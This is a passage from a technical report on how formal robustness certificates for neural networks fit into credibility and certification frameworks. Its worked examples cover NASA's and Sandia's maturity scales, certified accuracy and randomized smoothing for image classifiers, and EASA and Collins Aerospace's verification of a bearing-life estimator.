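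NASA comes closest to describing a verifier's method under a different factor, uncertainty characterization. If the size of the box matches the measurement uncertainty of the inputs, the certificate also gives limits on how far that uncertainty can shift the output. NASA lists interval analysis as an example of an acceptable method at Level 2. At Level 3 it lists Monte Carlo sampling, in which analysts run the model on many randomly drawn inputs. Sampling can miss a worst case that a proof would cover, but it estimates how likely each output is, which the proof's limits do not. A proof could therefore earn a lower level on this factor than a large random sample.

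### Validation: from test points to boxes

Validation requires a comparison with something outside the model. Oberkampf and colleagues look for experimental measurements. NASA also accepts a more detailed simulation as the reference for a surrogate, but only if that simulation meets the conditions for the level in question. If engineers have compared the bracket simulation only with measurements on a similar bracket, the simulation is at Level 2, and a surrogate tested only against it cannot score higher. NASA notes that a model of a spacecraft can reach at most Level 3 for validation before the first mission, because Level 4 requires results from the actual system.

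The certificate contains no such comparison, so alone it earns nothing for validation. It can, however, extend a comparison that somebody has already made. Let g be the detailed simulation. For any x′ in the box around a test point xᵢ, the surrogate's error has this upper limit:

> |f(x′) − g(x′)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| + |g(xᵢ) − g(x′)|

Suppose that the surrogate returns 200 MPa at the test point.

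| Part of the limit | Source of the number | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the surrogate within the box | Certificate | At most 4 MPa |
| Error at the test point | Test run | 6 MPa |
| Change in the simulation within the box | A separate argument | At most 5 MPa |
| Error anywhere in the box | Sum | At most 15 MPa |

With all three numbers, the engineer can make a claim about every point in the box, not just its centre. This is probably the best use of the certificate in this example. But the engineer still has to justify the limit on the simulation's change, perhaps with a textbook formula for brackets far from buckling. Without that limit, the certificate and the test run don't bound the error away from the test point. The claim also covers only the learned model's error against the simulation, so the simulation's error against real brackets has to be added.

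The 500 boxes also cover at most 0.008 percent of the input space, because each spans 2 percent of the range of each of the four inputs and so fills only 0.02⁴ of the space. Such a share would mean little for images, but it matters here because most combinations of load, thickness, temperature and stiffness describe a possible bracket. At Level 4, NASA's standard requires validation points to completely span the domain of operation. The 500 test runs might do that if the engineer spreads them well, but the boxes around them hardly help.

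### Recommendations for learned scientific models

Jakeman and colleagues make 16 recommendations for scientific machine learning, the use of learned models to predict physical systems or speed up their simulation. Like Oberkampf and colleagues, they treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree.

For code verification, they recommend simple test problems with known answers. For instance, developers can generate artificial data from a network with random weights, train a new network on it, and check whether the new network recovers the original weights or predictions. For the accuracy of solutions, they recommend realistic benchmarks from the intended application. Developers should measure how the error varies with the training sample and optimizer settings and, where feasible, with the size of the model and the amount of data.

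Developers usually evaluate one trained model on separate test data, which Jakeman and colleagues consider insufficient. For many equation solvers, theory predicts how fast the error should shrink as the mesh gets finer, so a slower rate points to a bug or too coarse a mesh. Neural networks generally have no known rate, and their error often stops improving because training gets stuck. Jakeman and colleagues still want developers to run and report convergence tests.

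Their twelfth recommendation, to quantify the model's sensitivity, refers to choices made in training, such as the random starting weights and the regularization (a penalty that discourages overly complex solutions), so a robustness certificate does not satisfy it. Five surrogates trained from different random starts might all earn the 2 percent certificate and still predict 180, 190, 200, 215 and 230 MPa for the same bracket, a disagreement that could not be detected from the certificates.

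Formal certificates have no role in any of the 16 recommendations. They would fit best under the last one, on explaining a model's predictions, which calls for quantitative evidence of properties such as robustness. There, Jakeman and colleagues cite earlier advice to evaluate how robust an algorithm is to variations in its inputs. A certificate would be evidence of this robustness, but they list such evidence as a way to build credibility, separately from verification and validation.

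### Several models connected together

Engineers often connect models from different teams or suppliers, so that one model's output becomes another's input. Barbedienne and colleagues, from the French research institute IRT SystemX and several companies, mostly in the car industry, call the result a simulation architecture. They examine five approaches to credibility, including the Predictive Capability Maturity Model and NASA's standard, and conclude that all five suit single models. Even if every model in an architecture is credible, errors that are acceptable in each model may add up to an unacceptable error.

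Certificates have the same problem. Suppose a second surrogate, with the same kind of certificate, predicts the bracket's fatigue life from its peak stress. Stress ranges from 100 to 300 MPa, so a box of 1 percent of the range allows a change of 2 MPa in each direction. The first surrogate's output can change by 4 MPa within its own box, which can take it outside the region where the second certificate holds, even if it starts at the centre. If both models are networks, the engineer could join them and verify the combined function, but that requires a new proof.

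Barbedienne and colleagues propose examining how much each model's error affects the outputs that matter for the decision. They find little research on this. Standard sensitivity analysis measures the influence of individual parameters, and it is unclear how to derive a whole model's influence from those results.

They also criticize existing approaches for relying largely on modellers' reports on their own work, especially when the models come from outside suppliers. A certificate could help here, because a customer could rerun the verifier instead of trusting the supplier. But suppliers often deliver compiled models to protect their know-how, and a verifier generally needs the network's weights, so the customer may still have only the supplier's statement that a proof exists.

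### Scores as the start of a discussion

*Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (Lin and Dinh, 2020) criticizes the Predictive Capability Maturity Model for describing its levels in words that can be obscure and suggest inconsistent criteria. For the surrogate, two reasonable assessors could disagree about whether a joint limit of 2 percent is a quantitative sensitivity analysis. Lin and Dinh work on nuclear safety, where experimenters often cannot reproduce accident conditions at full scale. They propose treating validation as an argument and expressing belief in each maturity level as a probability. This makes the experts' judgments explicit, but they still have to supply many of the numbers.

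Defenders reply that the scales were never meant to prove anything. In 2010, NASA compared its scale to a risk matrix, which frames a discussion of risk, and stated that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". At Sandia, Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, call the PCMM a communication tool that must include a discussion of the supporting evidence. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, describe it as a way to elicit experts' views. Oberkampf and colleagues report that one of the most important benefits of their assessments was that they led to conversations that would not otherwise have taken place.

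This is a good answer to the complaint that a high score does not show that a system is safe, but it is less convincing once a score becomes a target. NASA encourages programmes to set a threshold for each factor, and IRT SystemX's questionnaire for car makers and their suppliers has a minimum score for each area. A team one level short has a reason to present its certificate as whatever kind of evidence is missing.

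NASA's handbook offers some protection by recommending that assessors summarize the evidence and reasoning alongside the levels and state their own role in the project. For the bracket, the engineer would record the size of the boxes, the 2 percent limit and the 500 points under results robustness, and add that the proof does not rank the inputs. The engineer would record the errors at the 500 test points under validation. A reviewer could then see that the certificate and the test errors are separate evidence, and ask how much the simulated stress itself changes inside a box.

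## Image classifiers with certified accuracy

The simulation scales weren't designed for robustness certificates, so the bracket engineer had to work out which row a certificate belonged in. Image classifier researchers already publish a figure that looks ready for a score sheet, called certified accuracy. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness at a stated radius. An assessor who reads "66 percent certified accuracy" needs to know why the other 34 percent weren't certified and what the 66 percent shows about the classifier in use.

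### The 2026 results

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six image classifiers to the 2026 verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues report the networks' results. Four of the networks classify CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The other two classify TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 in the L∞ norm lets every value change by up to two steps, which a person would hardly notice.

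For each network, Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of the table adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives an upper bound on the true share of images that are both robust and correctly classified.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Certified plus undecided |
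|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

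The first network misclassifies 1,646 of its 10,000 images. It classifies 6,604 correctly with a proof, and the verifier ran out of time on 658. That leaves 1,092 images that the network classifies correctly but for which the verifier found a nearby image with a different class. (This count assumes that the verifier never ran out of time on a misclassified image, which is reasonable because such an image is its own counterexample.)

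All six networks come from certified training, which makes a network easier to verify as it learns. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on the training images, and certified training also reduces an estimate of the worst error anywhere in the region around each image. Kaulen's method, MTL-IBP, mixes two such estimates. A search for adversarial examples gives one that is usually too low, and the interval arithmetic used for the press gives one that is usually too high.

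Certified training lowers standard accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports that a seven-layer network of the same general type reaches 91.27 percent on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. Kaulen's networks for a radius of 8/255 reach about 57 percent. A developer who chose one of them for its certificates would get errors on about 43 percent of unaltered photographs instead of 9 percent. A score sheet with a row for certified accuracy should therefore list standard accuracy beside it.

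### How to score "unknown"

Ranking the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 by certified accuracy may put them in the wrong order. The normal network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wide network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61 percent, which is more than the normal network could reach even if all its undecided images turned out to be robust. The correct order depends on images that the verifier has not decided, including 1,433 for the wide network, on which it had already spent the equivalent of more than 16 days of computing. Kaulen argues that better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computing.

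Certified accuracy counts an undecided image as a failure. This is the right rule for a minimum claim because the true share cannot be lower than the certified share if the verifier's proofs are correct. Dropping the undecided images from the total would raise the wide network's score from 60 to 70 percent, but it would wrongly assume that those images resemble the decided ones, when they are undecided because they are harder.

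Treating "unknown" as a failure can still greatly understate a network's robustness. Mao and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and trains the network to resist them. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one such network withstood strong attacks on 72.41 percent of the test images. Its certified accuracy was about zero, because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The best network from certified training had a certified accuracy of 64.41 percent, but it withstood attack on only 67.69 percent of images. Although nobody can prove it, the adversarially trained network may well be the more robust of the two.

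A score sheet should record the shares of proven, violated and undecided images separately, with the radius, verifier and time limit, because violated and undecided images need different follow-up. A developer can give an undecided image more time or a better verifier, while a counterexample calls for changes to the network or a reason why it is harmless. In an assurance argument, an undecided image is not evidence for or against any goal.

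### Luck in training and testing

Training starts from random weights, so each random seed produces a different network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies between seeds by more than many of the improvements claimed in the literature. Mao and colleagues report that the earlier results they compare with are the best of three seeds. A published figure for a training method is therefore a poor guide to the next network trained with it, and an assessor should ask for the certified accuracy of the exact network that will ship.

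A random seed that yields many certified images on one test set may not do so on new images. The study of seeds compared the same networks on two test sets. On MNIST, networks with many certified images in one set tended to have many in the other, but the correlation was weak on a task of identifying frost on Mars.

Images that are difficult for one network tend to be difficult for others too. Mao and colleagues trained six networks on MNIST by six different methods and counted how many could be certified on each of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. On 452 images, none of the six could be certified, whereas there would be practically no such images if the networks failed independently. An engineer who pairs two differently trained classifiers, hoping that one will cover for the other, should therefore expect much less protection than their separate scores suggest.

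### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers need a network's weights and scale poorly to large networks. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it works with almost any classifier. It gives a guarantee in the L2 norm, and Mao and colleagues know of no exact method for that norm that scales to networks of practical size.

The smoothed version of any classifier f takes an image x and returns the class that f gives most often across all possible noisy copies of x. Each copy is made by adding random noise to every number in the image, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The most frequent class is A, with probability pA, and the runner-up is B, with probability pB. The next step is to derive how far somebody can move x before B overtakes A.

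1. Move the image a distance r in some direction. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Copies far ahead in that direction become more likely and copies far behind become less likely. How much the probability of a copy changes depends only on its position along the direction of the move.

2. Nothing is known about f except pA and pB, so assume the worst. A loses the most if f answers A only for the copies furthest behind, up to a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The copies behind the boundary have total probability pA, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x.

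3. After the move, the image is closer to the boundary by r, so the probability of A falls to:

> Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

4. B gains the most if f answers B only for the copies furthest ahead. By the same reasoning, its probability rises to:

> Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ)

5. A still wins if the first probability is larger than the second. Since Φ always increases, it is enough to compare the expressions inside the brackets, and A wins for every move shorter than:

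> r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so r = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. In the worst case, a move of length r could bring both classes to a probability of one half.

Many researchers replace pB with its largest possible value, 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the simpler formula certifies no radius when pA is below one half, while the full formula still can. For example, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.2, the full formula certifies a radius of about 0.18.

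A radius of 1.16 is hard to compare with 2/255 because the norms differ. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 1.16 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image changes each by about 5/255. The same distance could also turn one colour value from fully off to fully on, which a limit of 2/255 on each value forbids. Readers therefore can't interpret the radii on a score sheet unless it also lists their norms.

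### A statistical guarantee for a different classifier

Nobody can compute pA exactly, because there are infinitely many noisy copies. Developers instead draw a sample, count the answers and calculate a lower limit for pA that is correct with a stated confidence. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual settings as 100,000 copies and a risk of 0.001 that the limit is too high. Over 10,000 test images, a developer can therefore expect up to about ten limits that are too high.

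The sample size also caps the radius. If f gives class A with probability p, the chance that all N copies come out as A is p to the power N. When all 100,000 copies agree, the highest lower bound on pA at a risk of 0.001 is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With 100 copies, the cap falls to 1.5σ. At σ = 0.5, a camera system that can process only 100 copies per frame cannot certify a radius above 0.75, however stable its network is.

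The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, but not the original network f. f might misclassify x itself, or change its output when a single pixel changes, while the vote stays the same. If a car maker quotes a certified radius but installs f without the vote to save computing time, the certificate doesn't apply to the installed classifier. An assurance argument therefore has to include the noise level, the number of copies and the voting code in its description of the deployed system.

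### Averaging the radius

Smoothing gives each image its own certified radius. Some papers compare methods by the average certified radius, which counts each misclassified image as zero. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences and found that seven claimed the best results to date based on this average, without improving certified accuracy at every radius. They recommend that the field stop using the average.

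They illustrate the problem with a test set divided equally between two classes, say cats and dogs, and two classifiers. One answers "cat" to everything. The other is right about every image, with pA = 0.9. With σ = 1 and a risk of 0.001, their average radii are:

| Noisy copies per image | Always "cat" | Right about every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

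The lead changes twice as the number of noisy copies grows, although neither classifier changes. Beyond 200 copies, the useless classifier stays ahead. It gives every noisy copy the same label, so its radius for cats keeps growing as copies are added, while the better classifier's average radius can never exceed 1.28.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises very steeply near 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases its radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising pA from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image, which turns a wrong answer into a right one, adds the same amount. Raising it only to 0.49 adds nothing. Developers who want a higher average radius therefore do best to raise pA on images that the network already handles well.

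To test this, Sun and colleagues tried to raise the average radius by neglecting hard images. They dropped hard images partway through training, showed the network easy images more often, and searched for noise that could still fool it on the easy ones. The resulting networks had the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 of the methods they compared. The table compares one of them with a network trained on noisy images without these changes, both at σ = 0.5.

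| Training | Average radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The average rose by 35 percent while the share of correct answers fell by more than nine points. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores well on average but never learns some difficult faces.

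Sun and colleagues also concede that the field has made real progress at large radii, and the table supports this. The second network is clearly better if a hazard analysis calls for robustness at a radius of 1.0, while the first is better at 0.25. An assessor can choose between them only after somebody has fixed the radius, and the average hides the need for that decision. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, or the whole distribution of pA when sample sizes differ.

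### Certificates for wrong answers

The classifier that always answers "cat" has low certified accuracy because half of its answers are wrong. Its certificates would look excellent if they were judged without the labels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this objection in *Position*. They argue that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, rather than to the nearest adversarial example as researchers often say, and that the class predicted for the original input may already be wrong.

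Their example is a classifier that gives one fixed class a probability of 0.75 for every input. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula certifies a radius of about 0.34 around every image. The CIFAR-10 test set has equal numbers of images in its ten classes, so the classifier's certified accuracy on it would be 10 percent.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the usual reading is correct where researchers know the true class. This is the case for certified accuracy, because the test images are labelled, wrong answers don't count towards the score, and the developer knows that nobody has tampered with the images. The objection therefore doesn't apply to certified accuracy as a measurement on a test set.

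The objection applies fully when the classifier is in service. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign until the network classifies it as a speed limit sign. The system receives only the altered image, so a verifier running in the car has to certify a region centred on that image. If the image is far enough from the network's decision boundary, the verifier will issue a valid certificate for the wrong class. An unaltered image that the network misclassifies can also receive a certificate.

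A certificate for an image received in service can still be useful. Suppose an engineer can justify the assumption that no attacker changes an image by more than 2/255, and the received image has a certificate at that radius. The original image must then be inside the certified region, so the network would have given it the same class. The certificate shows that any attack did not change the network's answer, but not that the answer was correct.

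The developer could use the labelled test set to measure how often certified answers are wrong, by also running the verifier on the misclassified images and checking only whether the predicted class is stable. Certified accuracy does not include this error rate. For Kaulen's first network, the published figures put it between zero and 20 percent of certified images, because up to 1,646 wrong answers could be certified along with the 6,604 right ones. If the rate were 1 percent, a certificate in service would be a useful sign that an answer is right, at least for images like those in the test set. If it were 20 percent, a certified answer would be more likely to be wrong than the network's answers overall, which are wrong for 16 percent of images.

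Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable, actionable information that certification currently provides. This seems too strong for verifiers that run out of time, since the time limit may be why the certificate is missing. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

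They agree that even an incomplete improvement in robustness is an improvement, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. A claim written out in an assurance argument, such as "The predicted class is stable within 2/255 of the received image", is harder to misread than a high number in a column headed "robustness".

### Fog, rotation and unusual poses

All the regions so far limit the distance between lists of pixel values, and many ordinary changes to an image fall far outside them. A thin fog that mixes 10 percent white into every pixel changes a black pixel by about 25/255, three times the larger CIFAR-10 radius. A slight rotation also falls outside the region, as it did for the handwritten digit. An animal photographed from an unusual angle shows parts of its body that no small change to the usual photograph could produce. None of the certified accuracies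 above covers these cases. According to *From Snow to Rain* (2026), networks trained only on clean images can lose more than half of their accuracy under natural corruptions.

Certified training might still help with such changes as a side effect. Mao and colleagues tested this on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption, and on a similar version of CIFAR-10, using networks that had not seen the corruptions in training. Certified training helped against local changes such as blur, noise and pixelation, but networks trained this way did worse than ordinarily trained ones when the whole image changed, as with brightness and contrast. Mao and colleagues explain that certified training protects the immediate neighbourhood of each image, and a global change moves the image outside it. Fog raises brightness and lowers contrast, so these results give little reason to expect certified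 training to help with it. Unusual poses need new photographs because corrupting old ones cannot produce them.

Even the gains on corrupted images should be read with care, because Mao and colleagues measure the share of its normal accuracy that a network keeps on those images. A certified CIFAR-10 network with a normal accuracy of 79 percent that keeps nine tenths of it has 71 percent accuracy on corrupted images. An ordinary network that starts at 91 percent can lose more than a fifth of its accuracy and still match that. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were also not consistently the best on corrupted images. A score sheet should therefore list actual accuracies on corruption tests in a separate row and give no credit there for high certified accuracy.

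Researchers can also define the region as all the images that a given change, such as a small camera movement, would produce. This makes the certificate easier to connect to a hazard, because an engineer can measure how far a camera moves. However, the regions that verifiers can handle may be tiny. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns indoor photographs and camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a learned model of how images change and reports certificates against shear, a slanting distortion, for 76 of 100 images at a size of 0.1, but for only 4 at 0.2.

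## The bearing-life estimator examined by EASA and Collins Aerospace

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has listed what developers of learned components for civil aviation should show. In April 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace released *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a joint report on which of these certification objectives formal methods could help meet. They tried to meet some of the objectives by proof for a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last.

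ForMuLA did not approve that network. EASA presents the report as motivating opportunities "from a theoretical perspective" and recommends no particular method or tool.

### The estimator and its properties

Bearings wear out gradually and usually show signs, such as stronger vibration, before they fail. Engineers condense the sensor data into condition indicators, numbers that track the damage. The estimator takes a time window of recent indicator values and estimates the bearing's remaining useful life for maintenance staff on the ground. It is a convolutional network, which slides small sets of weights, called filters, along the window. Collins trained three versions on recordings of components degrading in flight. According to Ladner and colleagues, the versions differ in number of filters and input size, and all use ReLU.

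A made-up estimator with a single vibration indicator is enough to show the properties that EASA and Collins examined. Its window holds three readings, and it returns a life in hours:

> f(x) = 500 + 100x₁ − 200x₃

For the window (1.0, 1.2, 1.5) it returns 300 hours.

**Stability** limits how far the estimate can move when every reading is slightly wrong:

> for all x′ with |x′ₜ − xₜ| ≤ 0.05 · |xₜ| at every time t, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

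Here x₁ can move by 0.05 and x₃ by 0.075, so the estimate can move by at most 5 + 15 = 20 hours. The property holds for δ = 25 and fails for δ = 10. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, uses a slightly more general form, in which the output must stay between a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) that need not be equally far from f(x). This suits a bearing, because overestimating its life is more dangerous than underestimating it.

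**Monotonicity** requires that worse wear never lengthens the estimate. One way to write it uses shifts that do not shrink as time passes:

> for all s with 0 ≤ s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ s₃, f(x + s) ≤ f(x)

The estimate changes by 100s₁ − 200s₃, which is never positive because s₁ is at most s₃. In the competition's version of the problem, the shifts run from 5 to 20 percent. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, specify that monotonicity concerns an indicator's whole sequence of values in the window. In the made-up estimator, raising x₁ alone lengthens the estimate, as it should, because a bearing that started higher and ended at the same level has worn more slowly. A requirement that raising any single reading must shorten the estimate would therefore rule out a sensible design.

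**Robustness**, as aviation engineers use the word, concerns a set A of abnormal inputs, for which somebody has to specify an acceptable range of outputs:

> for all x′ in A, L ≤ f(x′) ≤ U

If the sensor fails just before the last reading and returns zero, the window becomes (1.0, 1.2, 0) and the estimate for a worn bearing doubles to 600 hours. This estimator passed the stability check at δ = 25.

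Like the bracket surrogate's certificate, these formulas do not contain the true value. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) therefore classifies stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements.

### From every window to the test windows

A stability requirement is normally global, meaning it applies to every window the estimator could receive. To use existing verifiers efficiently, Kirov and colleagues replaced it with local properties defined at the windows in the test dataset. They wrote these properties as linear constraints and checked them in two steps. They used abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval arithmetic, to try to prove each property, and falsification, which runs the network on individual inputs, to look for a counterexample.

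Kirov and colleagues conclude that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. EASA considers the demonstration concrete evidence that formal methods can contribute to verification, but adds that the tools need further development to handle larger models and models with many inputs. These conclusions concern the methods, whereas an assurance argument would need the verdicts, at a stated δ, for the specific network that maintenance staff will use.

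It would also need a reason to believe that the test windows represent all other windows. Kirov and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave to future work both empirical evidence and analytical bounds for the step from global to local properties. Until that work is done, the strongest claim the proofs support is that the estimator is stable at the tested windows.

Collins also contributed the estimator to the annual verification competition, to bring tool developers and the aerospace industry together. Points on that benchmark measure how well the tools perform. Under the rules described in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022), the best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, however many questions it left unanswered. Tools also earn points for finding counterexamples, so a tool could get a perfect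 score on the bearing benchmark even if the estimator violated every property. That score should therefore earn the estimator no credit on a maturity scale.

### Stability, generalization and robustness

Most machine learning papers would call the first property above local robustness. Cofer, who works at Collins, separates three kinds of unintended behaviour by where the inputs lie relative to the operational design domain and the training data:

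| Term | Inputs concerned | Example for a bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Small disturbances around training points | Every reading is up to 5 percent off |
| Generalization | Inside the domain, between training points | A pattern of wear that lies between two recorded ones |
| Robustness | Near the boundary of the domain, similar to abnormal inputs | A sensor fails and returns zero |

A local robustness certificate therefore mainly supports a claim about stability. An assessor who counts it as evidence of "robustness" because of its name would credit the model with handling abnormal inputs that nobody has analysed.

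Terminology varies even within aviation. Ladner and colleagues describe the Collins benchmark as having a robustness property, while Kirov and Rollini describe it as having a stability property. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe EASA's robustness expectations as covering both small disturbances and adverse situations. They also report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses "sensitivity" for the change in output when an input is disturbed. It is therefore safest for an assurance argument to state the formula itself, with the region written out.

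### EASA's learning-assurance objectives

EASA's concept papers on machine learning extend conventional software assurance with what EASA calls learning assurance. This is planned, systematic work meant to give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The papers divide the work into numbered objectives that cover data management (DM) and learning management (LM).

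EASA reports that formal methods can help with objectives on stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, and that statistical techniques can support them on data quality. The table shows how this applies to the bearing estimator, using Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of the numbered objectives.

| Objective | What the developer must show | What the proofs contribute |
|---|---|---|
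| DM-07, DM-08 | The data meet defined quality requirements | Nothing directly; statistical checks do this work |
| LM-02, LM-05 | The model meets its performance metrics on independent data | Nothing, since they contain no true lifetimes |
| LM-04 | Quantified bounds on generalization | Nothing until the property includes the correct output |
| Stability of the trained model | Small disturbances have small effects | Direct evidence at the test windows |
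| Robustness | Acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions | Evidence if the region contains abnormal inputs |
| Intended behaviour | The model does what its requirements describe | Monotonicity, as one such requirement |
| LM-06 | Conversion for the target computer does not degrade the model | Evidence if the developer repeats the proof on the converted model |

EASA also lists the stability of the learning algorithm among the subjects of ForMuLA. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data lead to similar models. A proof about one finished network cannot establish stability, which also depends on the other networks the developer might have trained instead.

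Even where a proof fits an objective, EASA has not set how much proof is enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting the objectives. For example, a developer who proves stability at 900 of 1,000 test windows would still have to negotiate how to handle the other 100.

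EASA has funded research into that question through the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), carried out by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis. The project published its final report in May 2024. EASA set it three technical tasks, on the completeness of data, on guarantees of generalization, and on robustness and stability, and counted ForMuLA as an input to the third. The consortium surveyed methods, tried the promising ones on toy problems, and then moved on to speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection for maintenance. It produced a generic development pipeline and recommendations. EASA (2024) describes the outcome as methods and tools that the project "identified and assessed", which falls short of an accepted means of compliance. The objectives stay fixed, and each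 applicant still has to justify its choice of tool.

### Proving a bound on generalization

Of the objectives, LM-04 comes closest to requiring evidence that the estimate is right. Developers usually meet such a requirement with a statistical bound on the error at a stated confidence level. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a method from Collins that gives a mathematical guarantee instead, for networks that approximate a function with few inputs, each with known limits.

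The method divides the input space into regions. For each region R, a verifier tries to prove that the error stays below a threshold τ, where g is the function that the network should approximate:

> for all x in R, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ τ

Where the proof fails, the developer obtains new data and divides the region further, using heuristics to choose as few new points as possible.

The verifier cannot evaluate g everywhere, so something has to limit g between the data points. Suppose, for an invented function of one input, that engineers know g increases, with g(2) = 10 and g(3) = 14. Between 2 and 3, g must then lie in [10, 14]. If the verifier shows that f stays in [11, 13] there, the error could be as large as 3, and a threshold of 2 is out of reach. The developer then computes g(2.5) = 12 and splits the region:

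| Region | Range of g | Range of f | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | [10, 14] | [11, 13] | 3 |
| 2 to 2.5 | [10, 12] | [11, 12] | 2 |
| 2.5 to 3 | [12, 14] | [12, 13] | 2 |

Both halves now meet the threshold, although the network has not changed. This result depends largely on knowing that g increases, and an assurance argument would need separate evidence for that.

This guarantee is far more useful to an argument than a stability certificate, because it includes the correct output and covers the whole domain once every region has passed. Clavière reports that the method formally verified the generalization of an avionics function. The method would not work for the bearing estimator as it stands. Halving each reading's range just once would divide the input space of a 100-reading window into about 10³⁰ regions, too many to check. It is also impossible to compute g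 on demand, because a bearing's true remaining life only becomes known when it fails.

The shape of the domain also matters, because a box that allows every altitude with every speed contains combinations that no aircraft can fly, and a proof can fail on one of them. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu proposes approximating the domain with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses a given set of points. Current verifiers accept such shapes directly. The hull can still include impossible combinations where the real domain has a dent, and a hull drawn around recorded flights can leave out legitimate unrecorded ones.

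### The rules in preparation

EASA's concept papers are guidance, and EASA is preparing regulation under rulemaking task RMT.0742. Meanwhile, it handles early applications through special conditions based on the papers. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of the year.

EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They opened a draft for consultation in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of the end of December 2026. The abstract for *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a keynote at the DATE 2026 electronics conference, describes the standard as still under development and predicts that formal methods will "play a large role" in the safety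 assurance of learned components.

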